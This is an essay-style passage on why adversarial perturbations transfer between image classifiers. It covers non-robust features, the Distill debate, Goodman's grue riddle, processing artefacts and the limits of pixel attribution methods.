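Trained image classifiers are more complicated than these theorems assume, but experiments suggest that their weaknesses also come from what makes them accurate. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, looked for directions in image space that strongly affected a network's labels. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, one such direction was a faint pattern of diamond stripes. Adding it to almost any image raised the score for "frog", and it caused the network to label an image of a deer as a frog.

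Jetley and colleagues then reduced the images to their components along a limited number of these directions. The networks often kept much of their accuracy, and the usual attacks lay largely in the same directions. Attacks confined to directions of little use for classification needed much larger perturbations. The experiment does not measure transfer between architectures, because they studied each network separately. But if two networks use some of the same directions to classify, a perturbation along those directions should affect both.

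One test by Jetley and colleagues did involve a modest kind of transfer. They made attacks for AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and tried them on the same network after shrinking each image from 227 to 200 pixels a side and enlarging it again. The share of images whose label changed fell from 100% to 33%. Making the perturbations five times as large raised the share to 94%, though as vectors they were still only about 1% as long as the images. This would be expected if resizing weakened the attack without removing its effect.

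### Data on which attacks do not transfer

Two classifiers can learn the same task from the same images and still have different weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with an altered version of the threes and sevens. On the original digits, adversarial examples transferred between a linear and a quadratic classifier more than 60% of the time. The researchers then changed two pixels near the centre of each image so that their values had opposite signs in a three and the same sign, both positive or both negative, in a seven.

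The product of the two pixels identifies the digit perfectly, and the quadratic classifier can use it. Neither pixel helps alone, because each is positive in some threes and some sevens, so the linear classifier still relies on the digit's shape. An attacker can fool the quadratic classifier by reversing the sign of the product, which hardly affects the linear one. Attacks on the digit's shape fool only the linear classifier. Both classifiers remain easy to attack directly, and fooling both at once requires combining the two perturbations.

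Transfer can also work in only one direction. Charles and colleagues trained 50 neural networks and 50 linear support vector machines, each on 10,000 random MNIST digits. Attacks on the networks transferred to other networks and, to some extent, to the support vector machines. Attacks on the support vector machines transferred well to each other, but did little more harm to the networks than random noise. This seems to conflict with Demontis and colleagues' finding that attacks on simpler classifiers transfer better. But they used only two digits, smaller networks and a different measure of size, and it is unclear which difference matters.

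The gradient rule also assumes that a perturbation changes the same quantities in both networks. This holds for pixels, since the first pixel is the top left corner of the picture in every network, but it need not hold for hidden units. Suppose an engineer copies a network and swaps the positions of its hidden units, along with the weights attached to them. The copy computes the same function, so every attack on the pixels transfers perfectly. But an attack that raises the value at the first hidden unit changes a different quantity in the copy and may have no harmful effect. An attack on hidden values should therefore transfer reliably only if the two networks happen to arrange those values alike, or if the attacker works out how they correspond.

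### Large sets of confidently labelled inputs

Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2021, and many used handwritten digits. In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli proposed a geometric explanation of adversarial examples in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* and tested it on 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers of varying robustness. The explanation concerns the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a label with high confidence, usually above 90%. To sample the set for "cat", they started from images of random noise and followed the network's gradient until the network classified each one as a cat with high confidence.

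They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupied. One of their measures, the participation ratio, is about 3 if the samples vary equally in three perpendicular directions and not at all in the others. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The participation ratio was about 3,060 for an ordinary network, about 250 for the most robust networks, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. More robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions, and random images lay further from those sets.

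Salvatore and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks are fragile because the set for each label fills so much of the space that every image lies close to it. But the sampling method may explain part of the correlation. Noise varies in all 3,072 directions, and a fragile network becomes confident after only a slight change to the noise. Its samples therefore remain almost as varied as the noise, so a short distance to the set tends to produce a high participation ratio.

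Their main experiments do not test transfer, and a simplified version of their geometry shows why large sets alone would not produce it. In this version, each network's "cat" set is a randomly placed flat surface with 3,060 dimensions and no edges. Each surface is about 1.4 away from a typical point. Two such surfaces meet in a region of 3,048 dimensions, which is only about 2 away, so an attacker who knew both networks could easily fool both. But an attacker who takes the shortest route to the first surface gets hardly any closer to the second, because the shortest routes to the two surfaces are nearly perpendicular. For that attack to transfer, the surfaces must have similar orientations, which having many dimensions does not give them.

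### Where the alignment comes from

Gradient alignment explains transfer only in a limited sense. For small steps, the cosine between two networks' gradients is the share of a direct attack's effect that transfers, so saying that an attack transferred because the gradients were aligned comes close to restating that it transferred. The cosine is still useful because it predicts transfer for untested inputs and perturbation sizes. But it doesn't explain why separately trained networks have aligned gradients when random networks do not.

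The best answers so far concern the data. Sevens and threes have different average images, and an accurate linear classifier has to respond to that difference. This sort of fact belongs in Egan's ecological component. It helps explain why the classifier's function is useful for telling the digits apart, and explains why the classifier fails when someone adds the difference between the averages to an image. A researcher could use it to predict failures in classifiers not yet built, just as they could use Ullman's rigidity assumption to predict trouble with a flag in the wind.

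Some shared weaknesses do not depend on any regularity in the environment. The theorem about linear classifiers with a single training set holds even if the labels are assigned by coin toss, provided that the classifiers can fit them, because the classifiers still share the same examples. With independent samples and random labels, the guarantee no longer holds, because fitting the labels would require weights too large for the theorem. The ecological component is therefore most relevant to cases like the 2013 experiment, in which attacks transferred between networks that had no training images in common.

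The digits with the special pixels raise a different problem for an ecological explanation, because facts about the environment alone would not predict that attacks fail to transfer. The environment contained two regularities, the shape of the digit and the product of the two pixels, and each classifier relied mainly on one of them. A researcher therefore also has to know which regularity each function depends on. This is no objection to Egan's account, which already combines the function with the environment.

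Facts about training are harder to fit into Egan's theory. Frei and colleagues proved that gradient flow leads to fragile networks even though robust ones exist for the same data. The environment is the same for both kinds of network, so it cannot explain why training produced the fragile kind. The training procedure is also not part of the function the finished network computes or the algorithm it runs. Egan's theory explains what a device does, but this question is about how the device came to be that way, like asking why evolution gave two species similar eyes. She could add an account of training without attributing any cognitive content, since the proof involves only clusters, labels of 1 and −1, and a rule for adjusting weights.

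None of these theorems identifies the relevant regularity in the case of GoogLeNet and the panda. The difference between an average panda photograph and an average gibbon photograph is far too crude to account for what a modern classifier has learned, so researchers have had to look for subtler patterns that many networks learn from the same kind of data.

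## Explanations by useful features that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues think these subtler patterns are real regularities in photographs that predict the label well, although people do not notice them. A perturbation that reverses such patterns in one network's input is likely to fool other networks that use them.

### What makes a feature useful or robust

The definitions cover a task with two labels, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that assigns a number to an input, such as how furry an image looks. Ilyas and colleagues scale each feature so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it tends to agree with the label:

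$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it still tends to agree after an attacker has done the worst allowed damage to every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations within the budget, and $\inf$ is the lowest value any of them can produce. A useful, non-robust feature is $\rho$-useful for some $\rho$ clearly above zero, but not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$. An attacker can therefore make it point to the wrong label on average.

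Suppose the task is to tell dogs ($y = 1$) from frogs. If furriness has an average agreement of 0.8 with the label, and no allowed perturbation can change the furriness value by more than 0.1, then furriness is at least 0.7-useful under attack. A faint pixel pattern may also have an agreement of 0.8, but if a perturbation can always push its value by 2 in the wrong direction, its agreement under attack is −1.2.

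In this framework, a classifier takes a weighted sum of its features and outputs its sign. Ordinary training optimizes only for agreement with the labels, so nothing in the objective favors furriness over the faint pattern.

### Ten thousand weak features

A useful non-robust feature can consist of many weak ones. Suppose each input has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and 10,000 independent numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $0.02y$ and variance 1. A classifier that uses only one of these numbers is right 50.8% of the time. The average of all 10,000 also has mean $0.02y$, but its standard deviation is only 0.01. Its mean is therefore two standard deviations from zero, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

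An attacker can shift every number by 0.04 against the label. This is 4% of each number's standard deviation, but it moves the mean of the average from $0.02y$ to $-0.02y$, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. Random changes of the same size do almost no harm. According to the theory, adversarial examples transfer between networks because any network that averages these numbers is vulnerable to the same shift, whatever its architecture or weights.

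The arithmetic is like that of the linear classifier with 10,000 inputs, but here two classifiers would have similar weights because of the data. Suppose each classifier uses its own 2,500 training examples to estimate whether each number tends to be higher for label 1 or label −1, and gives that number a weight of 1 or −1 accordingly. Each estimate is right about 84% of the time, so the two classifiers agree on about 73% of the weights. Each classifies about 91% of new inputs correctly. An attack made for one, with changes of 0.04, cuts the other's accuracy to about 31%, even though the two shared no training examples.

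A robust feature in the same data would not necessarily prevent this. If another feature is always 1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time, a classifier that uses only that feature will be right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. But ordinary training would not produce that classifier, because the average of the weak features is right more often.

Features can also be non-robust without being weak, as Ilyas and colleagues show with a theoretical model in which each class follows a normal distribution. Suppose one measurement has a mean of $y$ and a standard deviation of 0.5, while another has a mean of $0.1y$ and a standard deviation of 0.02. The second separates the classes better, because its means are five standard deviations from zero, compared with two for the first. The most accurate classifier therefore relies mainly on the second measurement, which an attacker can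 reverse with a change of 0.2. The same change to the first measurement would still leave it right about 95% of the time. In this model, vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distances that matter for telling the classes apart and the distance people choose as the attacker's limit.

### Training images without the non-robust features

To test the theory on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues first built a "robustified" training set, meant to contain only robust features. They used adversarial training to produce a robust ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. For each training image $x$, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps so that it produced nearly the same values as $x$ in the robust network's last hidden layer. They gave the result the label of $x$. The starting image was chosen without regard to that label, so only features that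 the robust network uses should connect the new image to it.

They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they built a second set the same way, but matched the hidden values of an ordinary ResNet-50. The control images mostly resemble the random images they started from, so their labels look wrong to a person. The table shows accuracy on the original test images, and the attack budgets are measured in L2 distance.

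| Training | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Changing only the training images made the new network much more robust, so ordinary training does not always lead to extreme fragility. The result was similar when the new network had a different architecture from the robust one, so the images probably do not merely encode the robust network's weights.

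The new network was still far less robust than the adversarially trained one. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured an accuracy of only about 12% under attack for networks trained on such images. Their test was harder because it used a stronger attack and a larger budget (4/255 in L-infinity, which on CIFAR-10 allows an L2 change of up to 0.87).

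### Learning from labels that look wrong

In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary photographs. They chose a target label for each training image and altered the image until an ordinary ResNet-50 gave it that label. They limited each alteration to an L2 norm of 0.5, which is about two of the 255 brightness steps per pixel value if spread evenly. They then gave the altered image its target label, so a picture in which a person would see only a car might be labeled "bird".

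"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes two training sets of photographs, each photograph slightly altered to make a network predict a target class and then labelled with that class. In one set the targets were random, and in the other each class was given the label of the next class on the list. A new network was trained on each set and tested on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, accuracy was 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% with shifted labels. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and fish, the scores were 87.9% and 64.4%.

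The shifted labels give the clearer result, because a network that learned from the visible objects would mislabel ordinary images. Every picture of a bird in that set has the label "cat", so such a network should call an ordinary bird a cat. But the new network gave the correct label to 43.7% of ordinary test images and the shifted label to only 16.2%, which shows that it had learned more from the perturbations than from the visible objects.

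The result depended on which network the perturbations were made for. When Ilyas and colleagues made them for an adversarially trained network, the new network gave the correct label to 5.8% of test images and the shifted label to 65.5%. This fits the theory, because a robust network should have few non-robust features for an attack to exploit.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether the same features could explain transfer. They trained five architectures on the set with shifted labels, and measured how often adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50 fooled ordinary networks of each architecture. The architectures that learned more from the altered images were also easier to fool. The pattern remained when they counted an attack as successful only if the target network gave the label the attacker had chosen.

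The theory therefore has implications for same-label transfer, unlike the gradient rule for two labels. If a perturbation towards "cat" adds patterns that predict "cat" in ordinary photographs, other networks that use those patterns should also classify the image as "cat". The implications are less clear for an untargeted attack like the one on the panda, which only pushed the image away from "panda", because removing panda features need not add gibbon features. Five architectures are also a small sample, and another explanation would fit the correlation. Architectures that resemble a ResNet-50 might process images similarly, which could make them both better at learning from its perturbations and easier to fool with them.

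### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a discussion of these experiments. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made perturbations that fool one network and almost no others. The method uses a first network $f$ and ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, with the same architecture but different random starting weights. The attack looks for an image that minimises

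$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y),$$

where $L$ is the loss, so $f$ has to give the wrong label while the other ten go on giving the right one.

With an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an ordinary attack succeeded against $f$ 99.6% of the time and produced the same chosen label in a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. The special attack succeeded against $f$ 98.6% of the time but transferred only 0.8% of the time. A new network trained on the special attack's images with shifted labels gave ordinary test photographs the correct label 2.5% of the time and the shifted label 75.9% of the time, so it had learned from the visible objects.

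A single network therefore has many weaknesses of its own, in addition to those it shares with others. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They say they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing a network's individual faults would not solve the problem. They add that the new images support their account of transfer, because perturbations that do not transfer to other networks also do not help a network trained on them to classify ordinary images.

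That reply is convincing about transfer. But Engstrom and colleagues also stress that networks trained on the shifted labels learned more from the non-robust features than from the visible ones, and Nakkiran's figures weaken that claim. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with an ordinary L-infinity attack, the new network gave the correct label to 23.7% of test images and the shifted label to 40.4%, so the visible objects had the stronger effect. Networks can evidently learn from the perturbations in both versions, but whether the perturbations or the visible objects have more influence depends on details such as the architecture and the attack.

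Nakkiran also shows that adversarial examples can arise when the data contain no fragile pattern. The task is to tell black images (pixel values near −1) from white ones (near 1), with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels reversed. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But after a network learned to fit 10,000 such images, including the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 reversed its answer on almost every test image. Stopping the training after one pass through the data produced a robust network. The fragility came from fitting the wrong labels, as the law of robustness would suggest.

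### What the second network learns from the first

Another critic questioned whether the perturbations were needed. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, reaching about 63% accuracy. Wallace then took the 18,768 training images that the network had misclassified and gave each one the network's wrong label, leaving the pixels unchanged. A new network trained only on these images correctly classified 49.7% of ordinary test images.

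According to Wallace, the wrong labels contain information about the first network, which learned from correct labels. If that network has learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse in a green field "frog". A second network trained on many such mistakes can learn the same association, which helps it recognise actual frogs. Engineers call this kind of copying distillation. In a more extreme case, Wallace used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels classified 91% of real digits correctly.

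Engstrom and colleagues reply that copying features from one network to another is what they propose, and that the second network can do well on new photographs only if the copied features are useful there. They also point out that the first network agrees with the labels on all of Nakkiran's special images, yet a network trained on those images learns nothing about the correct labels. Training labels that match the first network's answers are therefore not enough for the second network to do well on new photographs.

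Wallace's smallest example shows that a second network can recover what the first one memorised, even when it corresponds to nothing in the world. The example uses 32 random points on a square with random labels, so there is no regularity for a network to find. A small network memorised the labels, and a second network trained only on the first one's adversarial examples then gave 23 of the 32 points their original labels. Random guessing would do as well only about 1% of the time. The CIFAR-10 result is more significant because the test images were new to both networks. Ilyas and colleagues also tried a test set that other researchers had collected later, and the networks trained on altered images still scored 55% with random targets and 44% with shifted labels.

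Part of the score with random targets may come from features that people can see. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by 0.1. If the target labels are random, half of the images with the target "cat" start at 1 and half at −1, so their average is 0. The attack raises that average to 0.1, which is enough for a network to learn a little about how cats look. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with a simple classifier restricted to ten robust features. After training on the random targets, the classifier scored 23.5%, while Ilyas and colleagues reported 63.3% for a full network. After training on the shifted labels, it scored only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The attack cannot reverse robust features, so in that set they remain associated with the wrong label. This is another reason to rely more on the experiment with shifted labels.

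### Why the perturbations can teach

A theorem published in 2024 explains how a network can learn correct answers from images with wrong-looking labels. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, study networks with one hidden layer, two labels and nearly perpendicular training images. After long training by gradient flow, the sign of such a network's output for an input $z$ is the sign of

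$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n\, y_n\, (x_n \cdot z),$$

where $x_n$ is a training image, $y_n$ is its label, and every $\lambda_n$ is positive. In effect, the network compares the input with a single pattern, $v = \sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n$, which is a weighted sum of the images labelled 1 minus a weighted sum of those labelled −1.

The best attack on this boundary adds a small multiple of $v$ to an image to make the answer 1, and subtracts it to make the answer −1. If the target labels are random, a new network trained on the altered images can learn little about the labels from the images' visible content. But the sign of the added multiple of $v$ always matches the label, so the new network learns to use $v$, the same pattern that the first network uses on ordinary images.

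Kumano and colleagues make this precise by splitting the new network's decision rule into a part that comes from the mislabelled images and a part that comes from the perturbations. For a test image that slightly resembles many training images, the perturbation part is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$, ignoring constants, so the two networks give the same answer. They may disagree about an image that closely resembles a few training images, because the new labels of those images can outweigh the perturbations.

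Kumano and colleagues prove a similar result for perturbations added to random noise, so a network can learn to classify natural images without having seen one. A network can also learn from perturbations of just a few pixels. Later in the year, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removed the requirement that training images be nearly perpendicular and proved results for any data distribution, provided that the two-layer networks are wide.

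The 2024 theorems support both sides of the *Distill* debate. The perturbation is a combination of training images, so it contains features of the data, as Ilyas and colleagues say. But the theorems also show that the second network agrees with the first, as Wallace argues. The accuracy of their shared answers depends on whether the first network learned something that holds for new images.

### Features that other training methods miss

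Li and colleagues argue that a feature should count as really useful only if networks can use it under several methods of training. They built images containing only the features of an ordinary supervised network, meaning one trained with labels, and compared them with robustified images. Then they trained new networks on each set by four methods. One was ordinary supervised training. The others do not use labels:

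- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal values to two altered versions of the same image, such as two different crops.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches.
- Diffusion training teaches it to remove random noise from images.

To measure what each network had learned, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on its internal values and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with the original images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the non-robust features kept 64.5% of the original accuracy under supervised training but only 14.1% under diffusion training. The robust features kept 88.0% and 86.1%, respectively. On CIFAR-10, the lowest result across the four methods was 30.7% for non-robust features and 79.1% for robust ones.

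Adversarial examples also transferred well between three supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both used ResNet-50. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method.

This is an important limit on how far non-robust features can explain transfer. If such features in the photographs were enough to produce it, networks trained on the same photographs should share weaknesses regardless of training method. The training method evidently helps determine which regularities a network uses, as in Frei and colleagues' theorem about networks trained by gradient flow.

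But the results do not show that the non-robust features are unreal. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as useful if it correlates with the label, and the three other methods do not use labels. A faint pattern that identifies cats would help a network classify them, but it may do little to help another network fill in a missing patch. If cropping or recolouring an image disturbs the pattern, contrastive learning may even make a network insensitive to it.

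### Useful features and the riddle of "grue"

A deeper problem is that the definition of a non-robust feature is too broad. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) distinguishes two ways to build one. An "ensemble" combines many individually weak and fragile features, like the 10,000 numbers above. A "containment" mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one.

For example, a feature could be the sum of furriness, which has an agreement of 0.8, and a pixel pattern that is unrelated to dogs or frogs but that an attacker can change by 2. After rescaling, this mixture has an agreement of about 0.57, and an attack can push it below −0.8. It meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although only the furriness makes it useful. The experiment with shifted labels shows that networks do not learn only from mixtures like this. If they did, the attack would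 alter just the useless pixel pattern, so the fur would stay attached to the wrong label and the new network would learn the shifted labels.

Nakkiran objects that under this definition every data set has non-robust features. For any robust feature, one can define another that has the same value on every image that occurs, but a different value on some very similar images that never do. The second feature is as useful as the first, but it is not robust.

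The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about scientific reasoning, which he called the new riddle of induction. A thing is "grue" if it is green before some future time $t$ or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence seems to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two claims imply different colors for emeralds after $t$. Goodman asked why scientists are right to extend one of these descriptions to new cases and not the other.

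Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, applies Goodman's riddle to deep learning. The philosopher W. V. Quine had answered Goodman by appealing to evolution. People naturally group green things together because tracking such properties helped their ancestors survive, and this gives some reason to trust the grouping. Buckner replies that Quine's answer does not show that other properties are unreliable. Quine expected mature sciences to move beyond the similarities people first notice. Some birds have a fourth kind of colour receptor and can see differences in plumage that are real but invisible to most people. A network's features might be similar, so people's inability to see a pattern is weak evidence that the pattern is spurious.

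### Patterns produced by the processing

Ilyas and colleagues treat non-robust features as part of the data, while some earlier researchers had attributed adversarial examples to accidents of the training sample. Buckner suggests a third possibility, that some of the features may be processing artefacts, which arise from how a particular method of measurement or analysis interacts with the world. A lens flare, for example, is not an object in the scene, but it is not random either, since a photographer can use it to work out where the sun was.

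Buckner also gives a mathematical example, the Gibbs phenomenon. Suppose a signal jumps from −1 to 1 at $x = 0$, stays there for half a cycle and then drops back. A Fourier series approximates it by adding up smooth waves:

$$S_n(x) = \frac{4}{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1}.$$

Just after the jump, the sum rises above 1, and adding more waves moves this overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. With five waves, the sum peaks at about 1.18, 18 degrees past the jump. With 125 waves, the peak is still about 1.18, but only 0.72 degrees past. The overshoot reliably shows where the signal jumps, but its height is misleading as a measure of the signal's height.

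Artefacts could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Everyone who approximates this signal with 125 waves gets the same overshoot because they apply the same method to the same signal. Similarly, separately trained networks could share errors because they process similar photographs in similar ways. This would fit Li and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer across architectures but poorly across training methods.

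Superposition, which Gorton and Lewis propose as the cause of adversarial examples, could also produce artefacts in Buckner's sense. The interference between concepts comes from how the network stores them. But it would also depend on which concepts the network learned from its data, so networks trained on similar data might share some of the interference.

A pattern that is part of the photographs belongs in the ecological component of Egan's account. If the pattern is an artefact, facts about the photographs alone will not explain the errors. The explanation must also describe the function the network computes or how training produced that function, though it need not say what any hidden state represents.

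### How to tell signal, noise and artefact apart

The three possibilities make different predictions about where a pattern should appear.

| Question | Noise in the training sample | Signal in the images | Processing artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it predict the labels of new images? | No | Yes | Often |
| Do networks with separate training samples share it? | No | Yes | Yes, if they share a method |
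| Does it remain when the method changes? | No | Usually | Rarely |
| Can someone measure it without the trained network? | No | Yes | No, unless they reproduce the processing |

The experiments with shifted labels are strong evidence that the perturbations ordinary attacks produce are not just noise, since networks trained on images with those perturbations learned to classify new images. Nakkiran's special perturbations behave more like noise, because other networks do not respond to them. The main remaining question is whether the patterns that transfer between networks are signals or artefacts.

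The best evidence would be a measurement made directly on photographs. A researcher who suspects that a certain fine texture identifies gibbons could write down a formula for it, apply the formula to new photographs, and check whether it predicts the label. The photographs should come from different cameras and collections, since a pattern might predict labels in one collection merely because of how someone compressed or resized the files, and not because of anything about gibbons. Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can use non-robust features, but they did not identify any such texture.

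Another test could clarify how to interpret the results of Li and colleagues. Researchers could add a faint pattern to ordinary photographs, using a different one for each label so that the pattern is a real signal in the data. They could then train networks by all four methods. If the methods that do not use labels fail to learn the pattern, their failure with non-robust features is no evidence that those features are artefacts. If they do learn it, the case that non-robust features are artefacts becomes much stronger.

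## What feature attributions and readings of hidden units explain

A researcher looking for the texture that led GoogLeNet to output "gibbon" could start by asking which pixels or hidden units produced that output. Feature attribution scores the pixels, while describing what a hidden unit responds to usually means attributing content to it.

### Three ways to score a pixel

A gradient map, the simplest kind of feature attribution, scores each pixel value by its entry in the gradient of the loss or of some label's score. Goodfellow and colleagues made their perturbation from the signs of a gradient map. But such a map describes the effects of only very small changes to the pixel values.

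Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, covers larger changes. It starts from a baseline input $x'$, often a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$, adding up the effect of each number along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt.$$

Here $F$ is the output of interest, such as the gibbon score. The pixel scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. With a black baseline, a map of the altered panda mostly shows how the photograph contributes to the gibbon score. Using the original photograph as the baseline would isolate the effect of the perturbation.

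Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a reward among players who worked together. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all $n$ parts of an input, and let $v(S)$ be the output when only the parts in $S$ are present. The score of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \Omega \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

which is the average amount that part $i$ adds, over every order in which someone could add the parts. These scores are also complete.

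The three methods agree about linear functions if each gradient is multiplied by the change in its input, but they can disagree about other functions. If $F = ab^2$ and both inputs rise from 0 to 1, the output also rises from 0 to 1. The gradient at the start is zero for both inputs. Integrated gradients gives $a$ a third of the credit and $b$ two thirds, while Shapley values give each of them half. Each answer is correct by its method's definition, so readers need to know which method produced a map to interpret it.

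### The limits of pixel maps

An attribution map can be accurate and still explain very little. GoogLeNet's gibbon score rose by more than 5 relative to its panda score, and integrated gradients would divide this shift among 150,528 pixel values, or about 0.00003 each if they contributed equally. The map would correctly show that the error came from the whole image, but it would not identify a pattern that other networks might share.

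Attribution maps can also change abruptly when the output does not. A small ReLU network can compute the absolute difference between two pixels, $|a - b|$. With $a = 0.501$ and $b = 0.5$, the output is 0.001, and raising $a$ increases it while raising $b$ reduces it. Lowering $a$ to 0.499 leaves the output at 0.001 but reverses both effects. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives $a$ and $b$ scores of 0.501 and −0.5 in the first case and −0.499 and 0.5 in the second. Attackers can exploit this kind of instability to change an explanation without changing the network's label.

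Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorems cover methods that are complete and also linear, meaning that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, are two such methods. For reasonably flexible classes of model, these scores can be no better than random guessing at predicting how the output will respond when a feature changes.

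An example with a single input shows why. The functions $F(x) = x$ and $F(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ both equal 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so completeness gives the input a score of 1 in both. But at $x = 1$, a slight increase in the input raises the first function and lowers the second. Adversarial examples depend on this local behaviour. The problem is milder if the baseline is the original photograph, because a network that is nearly linear over such a short distance cannot switch from rising to falling along the way. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that running a model on many altered inputs can answer a specific question about it better than a complex attribution method can.

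In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Eamon Duede (2023) distinguishes interpreting a model to learn how it reaches its outputs from interpreting it to learn about the world. A pixel map helps with the first. It may show where GoogLeNet responds to the perturbation, but researchers would still have to check whether the same pattern distinguishes gibbons from pandas in ordinary photographs.

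### Perturbations whose parts work together

Scores for single pixels say nothing about transfer, but scores for pairs do. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, treated the parts of a perturbation as players trying to fool the source network. They defined $v(S)$ as the highest wrong label's score minus the correct label's score when the attacker applies only the parts in $S$. The interaction between two parts is the extra effect they have together:

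$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq \Omega \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\big].$$

Suppose a network's panda score is 2 higher than its gibbon score, so $v$ is −2 before the attack. Perturbing only the left or only the right half of the photograph raises $v$ to −1.5, but perturbing both halves raises it to 1, and the network classifies the image as a gibbon. If the two effects added up, $v$ would reach only −1 and the classification would still be panda. The interaction is $1 + 1.5 + 1.5 - 2 = 2$.

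Wang and colleagues found that perturbations with weaker interactions transfer better. They attacked image classifiers from two families, two ResNets and two DenseNets, and tried the attacks on networks from the other family. With all perturbations at the same L2 length, average interaction was negatively correlated with average effect on the target network. Each data point was an average over all the test images for one setting of the attack, so the correlation shows which kinds of attack transfer, but not which images they work on.

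Adding a penalty for interaction to an ordinary attack made on a DenseNet-201 raised its success rate against an Inception-v4 from 37.6% to 63.0%. Transfer also improved between most other pairs of networks. One exception was an attack made for three networks at once, whose success rate against DenseNet-201 fell from 96.8% to 94.0%. Even perturbations optimised only for low interaction, and not to cause a wrong label, transferred moderately well.

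The mathematics connects this finding with gradients. Wang and colleagues proved that, when higher-order terms are negligible,

$$I_{ij} \approx \delta_i\,\delta_j\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j},$$

where $L$ is the quantity the attacker wants to raise. Interactions therefore measure how much the attack gains from the curvature of the source network's function. An attack with many small steps can follow the curve, and they proved that it tends to produce stronger interactions than a single large step. A likely explanation for the correlation is that networks share more of their gradients than of their curvature. But weak interactions cannot be enough for transfer. In a linear classifier every interaction is zero, and an attack on one random linear classifier still does almost nothing to another.

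Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, explained the correlation by noting that different networks may rank different wrong labels second. If the source network's second choice is "gibbon", an attack may coordinate many pixels to raise its gibbon score, but this will help less against a target network whose second choice is "sloth". They also separated interactions by order, the number of other parts that must be present. High-order interactions made up most of an attack's effect and transferred less well than low-order ones. In a related analysis of the input variables, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified Game-Theoretic View of Adversarial Perturbations and Robustness*, found that attacks mainly affect high-order interactions.

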